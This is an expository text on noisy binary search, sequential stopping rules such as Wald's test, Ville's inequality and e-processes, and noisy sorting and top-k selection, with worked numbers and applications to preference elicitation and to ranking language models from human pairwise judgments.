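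Many preference experiments vary one option against a fixed one instead. In the protocol of *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates*, the experimenter offers different amounts of a reward against a fixed reference, fits an S-shaped curve to the choice frequencies, and reads off the amount chosen half the time. Noisy binary search looks for the same point but concentrates its questions near it. The point may not be sharply defined, though. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people randomise between a fixed option and a varying one, and most people did so in most questions, over very large ranges of values. A good answer is easy to find when the range is this wide, but it gives little information about what the person values.

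Each coin can also represent a yes-or-no question put to a random member of a population. A seller who posts a price to a new buyer each time sees only whether that buyer accepts, and Karp and Kleinberg suggest searching for the highest price that yields a given volume of sales. In *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (2025), Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues point out that asking a randomly chosen user whether their value is at most m is like tossing a coin whose probability of heads is the share of users for whom this is true. With τ = 1/2, the search finds the median. The randomness here comes from the choice of user, so every answer may be truthful.

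### Repetition and two older algorithms

Plain repetition still works in this model. Suppose every majority verdict on a clear comparison, one at least ε from the target, is right, while verdicts on close comparisons may be right or wrong. Binary search ends between two coins. The verdict on the lower coin was "below the target", so its probability is less than τ + ε. The verdict on the upper coin was "above the target", so its probability is greater than τ − ε. The interval between them therefore overlaps the tolerance band, and the answer is good. The union bound includes only the clear verdicts, but there may be log₂ n of them, so the log log n factor remains.

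Karp and Kleinberg remove that factor with two algorithms. Both first replace each toss with the majority result of repeated tosses, so that clear comparisons have an error rate of at most 1/6.

The weighting algorithm then updates the candidates' weights in a ratio of only 3 to 2 after each verdict. When the learner asks about a place that isn't good, the logarithm of the right candidate's weight rises by at least 0.04 on average. When it asks about a good place, the logarithm falls by at most about 0.02 on average. If at most half of the questions were about good places, the logarithm therefore rises by at least 0.01 per question on average, and the right candidate very probably ends with more than half of the weight. If more than half were about good places, the median of all the places asked about is itself good. A short test at the end decides whether to return the candidate with the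 most weight or the median.

Like the algorithm of Feige and colleagues, the backtracking algorithm walks on a tree of ranges. It needs an extra test because it may pass a good answer high up in the tree, where no chain of copies keeps the walk there. Periodically, it tosses each of the range's two end coins 300 ln n times and stops if one looks nearly fair. For 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.1, each coin is tossed 2,073 times and each toss is a majority of 359 answers, so a single test takes about 1.5 million answers. This explains much of the 2.9 million answers that the algorithm needed in experiments.

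### A credit for good questions

In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Lucas Gretta and Eric Price keep the full Bayesian update, which multiplies weights by 1 + 2ε or 1 − 2ε. The right candidate may now gain weight too slowly. An answer at margin ε carries I bits of information, where I = 0.029 for ε = 0.1. If comparisons near the favourite have a margin of 0.06 instead of 0.1, the logarithm of the right candidate's weight rises by only 0.0057 bits per question on average, a fifth of the planned rate. If those answers are no better than coin flips, it falls by about 0.029 bits per question.

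But with a tolerance of 0.1, the settings next to such comparisons are acceptable answers. If a search gains weight too slowly, it must be spending its time among acceptable answers, and the proof formalizes this by crediting the learner for that time.

At each step the learner finds the setting that contains the median of the weight and asks about the nearer of the two comparisons beside it. We call the question good if that setting is a good answer. Let a be the setting where the probabilities cross 1/2, w(a) its share of the weight, T the number of questions so far and G the number of good ones. For a share γ that we choose, define the *potential*

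Φ = log₂ w(a) + 6I · (G − γT).

The potential rises by at least (1 − 6γ)I on average with every question, whatever the history. There are two cases.

- **The question is not good.** The answer favours a with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so log₂ w(a) rises on average by at least (½ + ε) log₂(1 + 2ε) + (½ − ε) log₂(1 − 2ε), which is exactly I. The second part of Φ falls by 6γI.
- **The question is good.** The answer may be a fair coin toss, and log₂ w(a) may fall. Gretta and Price show that the average fall is at most 5I. (For τ = 1/2 it is close to I, and the slack covers other targets.) The second part of Φ rises by 6I(1 − γ), which leaves at least (1 − 6γ)I.

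The learner can't tell which case it is in, but the analysis still works because the history determines the next question and the bound holds for both kinds of question.

The potential starts at −log₂ n, so after T questions its expected value is at least (1 − 6γ)IT − log₂ n. To show that the actual value is rarely much lower, Gretta and Price apply Freedman's inequality. The credit adds no randomness, because the learner picks the question before hearing the answer. The only random part of a step is the change in log₂ w(a), whose variance is at most a constant times I. The potential is therefore positive with probability at least 1 − δ after

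(1 + O(γ)) / I · (log₂ n + O(√(log n · log(1/δ))) + O(log(1/δ)))

questions. A weight share is never above 1, so log₂ w(a) is never positive. If Φ is positive, G must exceed γT, which means that more than a share γ of all the questions were good.

Freedman's inequality matters for targets far from 1/2. At τ = 0.9, the variance of a step is nearly three times smaller than the maximum its range allows. At τ = 1/2, the range form of Azuma's inequality does about as well. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, Azuma's bound requires 1,711 questions with 1,024 candidates and 2,822 with a billion. Increasing the share γ to 0.1 raises the requirement for 1,024 candidates to 7,458 questions.

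The proof assumes that each coin's tosses are independent. This assumption is most plausible for clear questions, on which hardly anyone in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments randomised. On close calls, a person who remembers earlier answers and deliberately alternates could break the limit of 5I, because at ε = 0.1 one unfavourable answer lowers log₂ w(a) by 0.32 bits, or 11 times I.

### From good questions to a final answer

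More than a share γ of the learner's recorded questions are good, but it can't identify which ones. The good settings are neighbours on the scale, so sorting the questions by position puts the good ones in one unbroken block. In the example with a billion candidates, the block has at least 29 entries, so taking every 29th entry from the sorted list leaves 97 candidates, at least one of them good.

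A second, much shorter search picks from this list. It may return a single setting or a gap between two listed settings. Gretta and Price show that when it returns a gap, one of those two settings must be good. The learner chooses between the two by estimating the probability of heads beside one end of the gap.

Because the estimate is inexact, a setting just inside the tolerance could appear to be outside it. The learner therefore searches with a stricter tolerance ε′, which leaves the difference between ε′ and ε as room for error. Each of the three stages (the long search, the short search and the estimate) may fail with probability up to δ/3, so by the union bound the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

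For short lists, the final estimate requires most of the answers. With 1,024 candidates, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the published rule sets ε′ to two thirds of ε and requires an estimate accurate to within 1/60. By Hoeffding's inequality, that estimate alone takes more than 10,000 answers, while plain repetition needs about 3,500 for the whole search.

### Bounds and experiments

Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms take a number of questions of order

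log n · log(1/δ) / ε².

The factor log(1/δ) multiplies everything because the basic search succeeds only with a fixed probability, such as 3/4. To do better, a learner can repeat the entire search and take the median result, which is good whenever more than half of the results are. Gretta and Price's bound for τ = 1/2 is

(log₂ n + O(log^(2/3) n · log^(1/3)(1/δ)) + O(log(1/δ))) / I.

Here the terms that account for reliability are added to log₂ n. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the older bound for every n, but in the newer one it changes only these added terms, which shrink relative to log₂ n as the list grows. They still matter for short lists. With 1,024 candidates and δ = 0.01, the middle term is about 6 before its unstated constant, compared with 10 for log₂ n. The theorem also requires ε below 1/4 when τ = 1/2, so it doesn't directly cover the running example's margin of 0.3.

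The middle term is never larger than the other two combined, so the bound simplifies to order log(n/δ)/ε². Lau and Scarlett (2025) use this simpler form in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, and choose the algorithm because its query complexity has the best known scaling.

The newer method also handles other targets with fewer answers. Suppose a designer wants the price that 80% of buyers accept. Karp and Kleinberg turn this into a search for 1/2 by pairing each answer with an artificial coin that lands heads with probability 0.625. They count a success only if the buyer accepts and the coin lands heads. This conversion shrinks the margin from ε to 0.625ε. Gretta and Price avoid the loss by choosing a slightly different quantile of the weights and adjusting the update factors. For small ε, their direct search gets about four times as much information from each answer at this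 target.

Gretta and Price tested the methods on four kinds of simulated scale, all with ε = 0.1. Two had a constant margin, with targets of 1/2 and 3/4. In the third, every comparison below the target had a margin of only 0.06. The fourth had a gradual transition across 10 ln n coins. To find the budget each method needed, they used their own algorithm, treating each possible budget as a coin in an increasing sequence because a larger budget makes success more likely. They allowed a failure probability of about 0.15, much looser than 0.01.

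In these experiments, the new method overtook plain repetition at about 1,000 candidates, but Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms never did. Repetition's extra factor, ln log₂ n, is only 3.4 even for a billion candidates. Gretta and Price estimate that the older algorithms, even after tuning, replace this factor with constants of about 31 and 2,000.

The tested version was simpler than the one in the main proof. It used ε instead of ε′ in the updates, which Gretta and Price say preserves the theorem, and plain repetition for part of the final stage. The short second search still used 28% of the answers, although in theory it adds little to the total. Gretta and Price conjecture that the learner could skip this search by running the main one slightly longer and returning the median of the last few places it asked about.

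They also leave open how to ask fewer questions when a respondent is more reliable than expected. If every comparison has a margin of 0.3 but the learner sets ε to 0.1, the leading term for 1,024 candidates is 344 questions, compared with 36 if the learner knew the margin.

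## Deciding when to stop asking

A stopping rule lets the learner ask fewer questions when the person's answers turn out to be clear and consistent. However, the bound behind the rule must hold whenever the learner stops, and an ordinary Chernoff bound holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance.

### Checking after every answer

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a person prefers option A to option B, but the person is indifferent, so each answer is a coin toss. If the learner fixes the number of answers, t, in advance, then by the additive Chernoff bound, A leads B by √(2t ln(1/δ)) or more answers with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01, the learner may conclude that the person prefers A if A wins all of 10 answers, at least 66 of 100 or at least 548 of 1,000.

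Suppose the learner checks after every answer and stops as soon as A's lead is large enough. A single check after 1,000 answers would give a false conclusion with probability 0.0013, well below the limit of 0.01. Checking after each of the 1,000 answers raises that probability to about 0.02. The probability reaches 0.01 after roughly 100 answers and rises by a little more than 0.01 with each further tenfold increase in the number of answers. If the tie is exact, the probability approaches 1, because the lead after t fair coin tosses sooner or later exceeds any fixed multiple of √t.

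The Chernoff bound limits the risk of each check separately, and these risks add up over many checks. In the proof, the best λ depends on t, so a learner that checks at every t in effect uses a different proof each time.

### Stopping at a lead of k

When the learner knows the error rate p, the simplest valid rule is to repeat a comparison until one answer leads by k. Take any sequence of answers that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead. The original contains k more wrong answers than right ones, so its probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times that of its mirror image. Summing over all such sequences gives the same ratio between the chances of a wrong and a right verdict, and therefore

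P(wrong verdict) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.2 and k = 5, this is 1/1,025, or about 0.001. Only the lead matters, so a score of 25 to 20 is as convincing as 5 to 0.

The average length follows from *Wald's identity*. If each step has expected value m given the history, and the learner takes N steps, then the expected sum of the steps is m · E[N]. The learner decides whether to take step t before seeing its result, so step t contributes m times the probability that the learner takes it. These probabilities add up to E[N]. The identity holds when the steps are bounded and E[N] is finite.

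Here each answer increases the lead of right over wrong by 1 − 2p on average. The final lead is k or −k, so if q is the probability of a wrong verdict,

E[N] = k(1 − 2q) / (1 − 2p).

For k = 5 this is about 8.3 answers. The ten comparisons of the brightness search then take about 83 answers on average, compared with 210 for majority voting. The search fails with probability just under 0.01.

The rule also takes more answers when the comparison is harder. With an error rate of 0.02, reaching a lead of five takes about 5.2 answers on average. With an error rate of 0.4975, as for settings 300 and 301 in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, it takes 25. The verdict is then wrong 49% of the time, which does no harm if either setting is acceptable.

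Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, apply this rule to answers from language models. Their system solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves without a mistake. It made a separate request for each move and kept sampling until one move had k more votes than any other. The error has no known closed form when there are more than two possible answers, so they analyse the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same alternative. Their formula is the one above, with p as the probability of a correct vote.

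The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.01 and a million moves, a lead of three would leave about one wrong move on average, while a lead of four would lower the chance of any wrong move to about 1%. This calculation assumes independent errors. To reduce errors that several samples share, the system also discards responses with warning signs, such as a badly formatted answer.

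### Limiting long sessions

We can bound the risk of a session much longer than the average of 83 answers by comparing the total numbers of right and wrong answers. Each finished comparison adds at most 5 to the lead of right answers, and an unfinished one adds at most 4. If the search is still running after n answers, the right answers therefore lead by at most 49. If it is still running after 130 answers, at least 41 of them must be wrong, and by the relative-entropy bound the probability of that many wrong answers is at most 0.0081.

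A designer can use this to control both kinds of failure. With a required lead of six, the probability that at least one of the ten verdicts is wrong is at most 0.0024, and the probability that the search needs more than 152 answers is at most 0.0063. A learner that stops after at most 152 answers therefore fails with probability below 0.01. It uses about 100 answers on average, while majority voting always needs 210.

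### Ville's inequality

Let M be a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. *Ville's inequality* bounds the probability that it ever becomes large:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/δ at some moment t) ≤ δ.

To prove it, freeze M at the first moment it reaches 1/δ. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, so its expected value after n steps is at most 1. If M has reached 1/δ by then, the frozen value is at least 1/δ, which has probability at most δ by Markov's inequality. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited session.

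Markov's inequality bounds the risk of being misled at one moment, and Ville's inequality puts the same bound on the risk of ever being misled. Jean Ville published it in 1939, but Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, note that writers often credit it to Joseph Doob, who himself acknowledged that Ville had it first.

The Chernoff argument already contains a suitable supermartingale, e^(λSₜ) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)^t, provided that the error rate never exceeds p. For a fixed λ, Ville's inequality gives

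P(Sₜ ≥ (ln(1/δ) + t · ln(1 − p + p·e^λ)) / λ at some moment t) ≤ δ.

The threshold is now a straight line in t instead of a curve. Howard and colleagues show that each valid line touches the curve of fixed-time bounds at one point and lies above it everywhere else. In the example with the indifferent person, the line that touches the curve at 100 answers is 15.2 + 0.152t. After 100 answers, it requires the same lead as the ordinary bound, 30.3. After 25 answers it requires 19.0 instead of 15.2, and after 400 answers it requires 75.9 instead of 60.7. A learner that plans for about 100 answers can therefore check after every one, and it needs a noticeably larger lead only if it stops much earlier or later.

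The lead-by-k rule is also safe when p is only an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose p = 0.2, and let D be the number of wrong answers minus the number of right ones. Each wrong answer multiplies 4^D by four, and each right one divides it by four. Because each answer is wrong with probability at most 0.2, the expected value of 4^D never increases. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wrong answer ever leads by five is at most 1/1,024.

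### Wald's test and betting against a hypothesis

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, compares two explanations of the data. After each answer, the learner updates the ratio of the probabilities of all the answers so far under the two explanations, and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. With an error rate of 0.2, each answer multiplies the ratio between "A is better" and "B is better" by 4 or 1/4, so stopping at 1,024 or 1/1,024 is the same as stopping when one option leads by five answers.

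Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller expected number of answers. For a single comparison at this error rate, 8.3 answers is therefore the lowest possible average. This result doesn't extend to the whole search, because a learner can combine evidence from different comparisons.

Wald's test needs a specific error rate for each explanation, but *e-processes* do not. An e-process for a hypothesis is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. A large value is evidence against the hypothesis. If we reject the hypothesis when the value reaches 1/δ, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most δ.

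*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) explains the idea as gambling. The learner starts with one unit of money and bets on each answer, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. It can use all the earlier answers to choose each bet, but not the answer it is betting on. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy is likely to multiply the money a hundredfold.

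This gives a valid way to detect a preference when the error rate is unknown. Suppose A has won a of the t answers so far. The learner bets a share (a + 1)/(t + 2) of its money on A and the rest on B, and whatever it placed on the winning option doubles. If the person is indifferent, the expected amount stays the same. After t answers the learner has

2^t / ((t + 1) · C(t, a)).

After each answer, the learner computes how probable the answers so far would be if the person chose option A with probability p, averaged uniformly over all values of p from 0 to 1. It divides this by their probability if the person were indifferent and chose at random, and stops when the ratio reaches 100. That takes 11 identical answers in a row, or 69 of 100 for the same option. Checking a one-sided Chernoff–Hoeffding bound at the 0.01 level after every answer would require only 10 in a row, or 66 of 100, but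 that rule is invalid because the bound covers a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. With the ratio rule, if the person is indifferent, the learner reports a preference in either direction with probability at most 0.01, however long the session lasts.

The same method produces intervals for an average, such as how often someone likes a certain kind of reply. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run a separate betting game against each possible value and keep the values for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting intervals, called a *confidence sequence*, all contain the true average. This holds even if the learner stops because the results look good, although the observed average is then biased.

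### Stopping when one candidate has enough weight

With the weight updates described earlier, the learner can stop when one candidate has at least 1 − δ of the total weight. If every candidate is equally likely to be the favourite before any questions are asked, and the error rate is exactly p, then each candidate's share of the weight is the probability that it is the favourite. The learner's choice is therefore wrong with probability at most δ, no matter when it stops.

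Dereniowski and colleagues use Wald's identity to bound the average number of questions when each reply either confirms the proposed candidate or points towards the favourite. They follow the quantity

ζₜ = t + log₂(weight of the favourite after t questions).

The base-2 log probability of the true preference starts at −log₂ n. A right answer adds 1 + log₂(1 − p) and a wrong one adds 1 + log₂ p, so the average gain per question is I(p). For p = 0.2, the changes are +0.68 and −1.32, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.278.

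After t questions, the weight outside the heaviest candidate is at most 2^(−t), as the proof for fixed budgets established. Once ζₜ reaches log₂((1 − δ)/δ), the favourite therefore weighs at least (1 − δ)/δ times as much as all the others together. Its share is then at least 1 − δ, so the learner must have stopped by this point. A single answer raises ζ by less than 1, so at the moment of crossing ζ is at most log₂(1/δ) + 1. By Wald's identity, the average number of questions is at most

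(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / I(p).

In the running example this is about 63 questions, compared with a fixed budget of 107 for the same kind of reply. Long sessions are rare. The learner needs more than 200 questions only if at least 60 of the first 200 answers are wrong, which has probability 0.0005. For plain comparisons, the bound of Dereniowski and colleagues has an extra term of order log log n in the numerator.

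If some favourites are known to be more common than others, the learner can start with unequal weights, and the entropy of the starting distribution replaces log₂ n in the bound. Suppose half of all people favour the same setting and the rest are spread evenly over the other 1,023. The entropy is then 6 bits instead of 10, and the bound falls to about 49 questions.

### Why dividing the information isn't a proof

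Ben Or and Hassidim got such a result in their analysis of noisy binary search by dividing the information needed by the average gain per question. Dereniowski and colleagues object that this step needs justification and may add terms to the result.

Dividing the number of bits needed by the average gain per question can give too few questions. In an artificial example, a task needs one bit, and each question yields ten bits with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The average gain is one bit, so the division gives one question, but the learner needs ten on average. Wald's identity gives the right answer because it uses the ten bits the learner always finishes with, not the one bit needed. A proof therefore has to limit how far the last answer can overshoot the target. In the bound above, the "+ 1" covers this overshoot.

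The identity also fails if the expected number of steps is infinite. A gambler who tosses a fair coin until he is one win ahead always ends with a gain of 1, although his average gain per toss is zero. The noisy search has a finite expected number of steps because, by Chernoff's bound, the probability that a session reaches a given length falls exponentially with that length.

### When the favourite isn't random

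The guarantee for stopping at weight 1 − δ is an average over all possible favourites. With 1,024 candidates and δ = 0.01, the learner could always miss ten particular favourites, always find the others, and still stay within the limit on average. The guarantee would not protect someone with one of those ten favourites, and an adversary who knew the algorithm would choose one of them.

To protect every favourite, Dereniowski and colleagues replace δ in the stopping rule with a smaller δ′, of order δ² / (log n + log(1/δ))². A wrong candidate can win only if false confirmations raise its share from one half to 1 − δ′. They split this climb at its midpoint, from which the candidate reaches 1 − δ′ before falling back with probability of order √δ′, by the same formula as for the lead-by-k rule. A session has, on average, at most on the order of log n + log(1/δ) such attempts, so the total risk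 stays below δ if the constant in δ′ is small enough.

The stricter threshold does not change the leading term, log₂ n / I(p), but it raises the bound noticeably for short lists. If we set the unspecified constant in δ′ to 1, the bound for the running example rises from 63 questions to about 117.

On a scale such as screen brightness, the learner can keep the original threshold if it shifts the numbering of the settings by a random amount before it starts, because every favourite is then equally likely to be in any position. This doesn't work for general graphs, which usually lack the symmetry the shift requires.

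### Ranking language models with fewer human judgments

Stopping rules save the most when each answer is expensive. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to ranking language models by human preference. To compare two models, an evaluator picks a prompt, generates a response from each model and asks a person which is better. The aim is to find which model wins more often over a given collection of prompts.

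The method runs two e-processes on the same judgments. One measures evidence that A is better and the other measures evidence that B is better. If the person prefers A's response, A's process is multiplied by 2ν and B's by 2(1 − ν). If the person prefers B's, the multipliers are swapped. The method sets the bet size ν, which lies between 1/2 and 1, from earlier judgments. The comparison ends when either process reaches 1/α, where α is the error tolerance for that pair. By Ville's inequality, the weaker model wins with probability at most α. With ν = 0.8 and α = 0.05, seven judgments in a row for the same model are enough to end the comparison.

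If the two models are exactly tied, a verdict for either one is wrong, and a threshold of 2/α keeps the combined risk at α. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses the same threshold for four betting tests that share one stream of labels. Whatever the update's true effect, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses, so the risk of wrongly rejecting each can be α/2.

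Some prompts provide more evidence than others about which model is better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to predict which model will win on each prompt, and they choose prompts on which one model is likely to win clearly. So that the test still applies to the original collection, they multiply both e-processes by the prompt's original probability divided by the probability that the method would choose it. Poor predictions make the test slower but don't affect the error guarantee.

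For the ideal case in which the method knows the win probability on every prompt, they prove that the expected number of judgments is at most

ln(1/α) / G* + C,

where G* is the average growth of the better model's log-evidence per judgment and C doesn't depend on α. Suppose A wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, and the two are equally common. The best strategy asks about the first prompt 58% of the time. For α = 0.05, this lowers the leading term from 23 judgments to 21. If A won 75% of the time on both prompts, choosing between them would save nothing.

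With probability at least 1 − β, the number of judgments exceeds the leading term by at most a constant times √(ln(1/α) · ln(2/β)) + ln(2/β) + 1. These results require at least one prompt on which people disagree. Without one, the error guarantee still holds, but the expected number of judgments can be infinite. This happens, for example, when everyone prefers A on one prompt and B on another, and the first prompt is three times as common. A slightly smaller bet makes the expected number finite.

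To rank many models, the method uses a standard sorting algorithm to choose which pairs to compare, and it sets larger error tolerances for pairs that need many answers to separate. If the tolerances add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final ranking is the same as the one error-free comparisons would give.

The experiments replayed existing judgments from three datasets: LMArena (140,000 human labels), PPE (16,000), and UltraFeedback (63,000 pairwise examples). Quality is the average agreement between the ranking and the pairwise preferences, and a random order scores about 50%.

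| | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models ranked | 46 | 19 | 17 |
| Judgments used, full method with quicksort | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| The same with random prompts | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| The same with one tolerance for all pairs, equal to the full method's average | 11.1% | 22.3% | 11.9% |
| Tolerance of 0.05 for every pair | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Quality of the full method | 61.0% | 59.3% | 74.7% |
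| Quality of a Bradley–Terry ranking from all judgments | 62.6% | 59.8% | 75.0% |

The full method used 7 to 22% of the available judgments and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of quality compared with Bradley–Terry. Prompt selection accounted for a substantial part of the reduction in judgments, but with a tolerance of 0.05 for every pair, its benefit was clear only on UltraFeedback.

On LMArena and PPE, much of the remaining saving came from accepting more errors. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave every pair the full method's average tolerance, most of its advantage over a tolerance of 0.05 disappeared on LMArena and nearly all of it on PPE. Tolerances for individual pairs could be as high as 0.99, which allows a verdict on very little evidence. The rankings were good on these datasets, but that doesn't establish that each comparison was reliable.

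PPE also had too few labels to settle many comparisons. Among its top ten models, 23 of the 45 pairs had no statistically detectable winner even with all the labels. The method's ranking disagreed with the majority on ten pairs, nine of which were among those 23.

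## Rankings, best items and utility functions

The brightness scale has 1,024 possible favourites. Specifying a full ranking of 1,024 options takes 8,769 bits, and the weights someone places on ten features can take infinitely many values. Chernoff bounds still limit the risk of being misled when learning a ranking or a set of weights. But the learner now has to reach thousands of verdicts, and the number of answers it needs depends on how reliable each verdict has to be.

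### Sorting a whole list

Merge sort with majority voting takes order n log² n answers, because it makes roughly n log₂ n comparisons and must repeat each one order log n times to get every majority vote right. For 1,024 options, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, it makes 9,217 comparisons with 51 repeats each, which require about 470,000 answers. If the learner instead stops each comparison once one option leads by ten, the average total falls to about 154,000.

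*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, by Yuzhou Gu and Yinzhan Xu, gives the best possible leading term. If the failure probability has to shrink to zero as the list grows, the learner needs

(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))) · n log₂ n

comparisons, and this many are also enough, apart from terms that matter less as n grows. At an error rate of 0.1 the constant in front of n log₂ n is 2.27755. The earlier paper *Noisy Sorting Capacity* had placed it between 1.88322 and 6.21257. At an error rate of 0.2 the constant is 4.43, so the leading term for 1,024 options is about 45,000 answers, a tenth of the cost of majority voting.

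The first term covers the answers needed to learn the order. An ordering contains about n log₂ n bits, and each answer reveals at most I(p) of them. The second term covers the answers needed to check the order. Even a learner that starts with the correct order must confirm it by comparing each option with its neighbour until the chance of a mistake is about 1/n.

These two arguments show only that the larger of the two required numbers of comparisons is unavoidable, because the same answers might serve both purposes. To rule this out, Gu and Xu analyse an easier task. They divide the true order into blocks of log₂ n neighbouring options. A learner that compares two options from the same block learns, without error, that they share a block. Finding the blocks still takes about n log₂ n / I(p) comparisons between options from different blocks. Checking the order inside the blocks takes other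 comparisons, so the two requirements must be added together.

Their algorithm similarly separates the two jobs. It sorts a random sample of n/log₂ n options, then uses noisy binary search to place every other option between two members of the sample. Each search may fail with probability 1/log₂ n, or 0.1 for 1,024 options, so it needs few comparisons. Only the short lists between sample members need very reliable sorting. At the end, the algorithm moves the few options that landed in the wrong list.

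Inserting the options one at a time with reliable searches can't match this, because each search has to check an option against both of its neighbours. The second term therefore counts twice, and the constant at p = 0.1 rises to 2.67. The same doubling applies to any single search with plain comparisons, and it raises the lower limit for the brightness example from 41 questions to about 47.

### Finding the best few items

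Someone who wants to visit three flats out of fifty doesn't need to rank the other 47. An *elimination* method therefore drops each flat from the comparisons as soon as it's clear whether it belongs in the top three.

Let the *win rate* bᵢ of item i be the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from all the other items. The learner wants the k items with the highest win rates. In each round it compares every undecided item with a random opponent, and it counts the result only for that item. By Hoeffding's inequality, an item's observed win rate after t rounds is off by more than r with probability at most 2e^(−2r²t). Setting this equal to δ/(n · t(t + 1)) gives

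rₜ = √( ln(2n · t(t + 1)/δ) / (2t) ).

The fractions 1/(t(t + 1)) add up to 1 over all t, so a union bound over items and rounds limits the total probability of failure to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval of observed win rate ± rₜ contains the true win rate for every item in every round. This still holds when the learner drops items, because we can again imagine a table of answers filled in before the session, where the learner's decisions affect only how far down each item's column it reads.

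Suppose k′ places are still open. The learner rejects an undecided item when the intervals of k′ other undecided items lie entirely above its own. It accepts an item when enough of the others' intervals lie entirely below its own to guarantee it a place. Both decisions are correct as long as all the intervals are.

The *gap* Δᵢ is the distance from bᵢ to the nearest win rate on the other side of the cut between places k and k + 1. The learner has decided on item i by the time 4rₜ is below Δᵢ, because each of the two observed rates can be off by rₜ and each interval extends by another rₜ. Solving for t gives about

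(8/Δᵢ²) · ln(2n · t(t + 1)/δ)

rounds for item i. The total is the sum over all items, so each item costs about 1/Δᵢ² apart from the logarithm.

Suppose the best of ten draft replies has a win rate of 0.83, the runner-up 0.73 and the other eight 0.43. With δ = 0.01, the learner drops the eight weak drafts after at most 1,080 rounds and separates the top two after at most 22,100. It uses at most about 53,000 comparisons in total, rather than the 221,000 it would use if it kept all ten drafts until the end.

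Most of the 53,000 go to comparisons of the top two with random opponents. If the higher win rate also means winning the direct comparison, as it does under the Bradley–Terry model, a few hundred direct comparisons would settle the matter. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a 2020 method called SEEKS that takes advantage of this. It picks an item close to the k-th best, compares the others with it, and accepts the clearly better ones and rejects the clearly worse ones. It then repeats the process on the rest. With gaps measured between items directly, its cost is of order

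Σ (1/Δᵢ²) · (log(n/δ) + log log(1/Δᵢ)).

For one common error model, this is within a factor of log n of the best possible.

Goldberger and Rudi's own procedure gets the constant exactly right, but only in the limit as δ goes to zero. They assume that each item has a fixed utility within known limits, that the outcome of a comparison depends only on the difference between two utilities, and that the items ranked k and k + 1 are not tied. A *boundary pair* consists of one item in the top k and one outside it. The learner can return a wrong set only if it puts at least one boundary pair in the wrong order. When the learner is looking for the best three of fifty flats, 141 of the 1,225 pairs are boundary pairs.

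Goldberger and Rudi treat the choice of questions as a game. The designer decides what share of the comparisons each pair receives. An opponent then picks a boundary pair and changes the utilities just enough to reverse it, in the way that the designer's comparisons are least likely to detect. Let Γ* be the most information per comparison, measured by relative entropy, that the designer can guarantee against the opponent's best change. As δ goes to zero, every correct procedure needs at least about ln(1/δ)/Γ* comparisons on average. Γ* depends on the unknown utilities, so the procedure estimates them as it runs and adjusts the shares towards the best ones. Goldberger and Rudi prove that its average number of comparisons matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero.

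Suppose there are only two items, and a person prefers the better one 80% of the time. The hardest alternative to exclude is that the person is indifferent. The relative entropy between 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.193, so for δ = 0.01 the leading term is 24 comparisons. A learner that knew the error rate was 0.2 would only need to tell 0.8 from 0.2, for which the leading term is 5.5. Not knowing the error rate makes the leading term more than four times as large. With many items and δ = 0.01, terms that don't depend on δ may matter more than either figure.

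### Small budgets

Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, found almost no difference in average error between active ranking by elimination and simply counting wins. A language model judged which of two features would be the more interesting predictor, in one dataset with five features and another with seven. Sato used each method to estimate every feature's win rate from between 8 and 256 comparisons, and measured the error against estimates from 4,096 comparisons. The elimination method was too conservative and left many pairs unresolved.

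The interval formula above suggests why. With five features and 256 random comparisons, each feature takes part in about 102. Even with δ = 0.1, its interval is ±0.26, so the learner can separate two features only if their observed win rates differ by more than 0.52. After 64 comparisons, they would have to differ by more than 0.93. Until it can drop a feature, an elimination method makes much the same comparisons as a method that treats all features equally, and with only five features it has few to drop.

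Sato's measure of success also matters, because an elimination method may rank items better without estimating all the scores more accurately. It stops refining the scores of items it has already placed. Counting also has a practical advantage, since all its comparisons can run at the same time.

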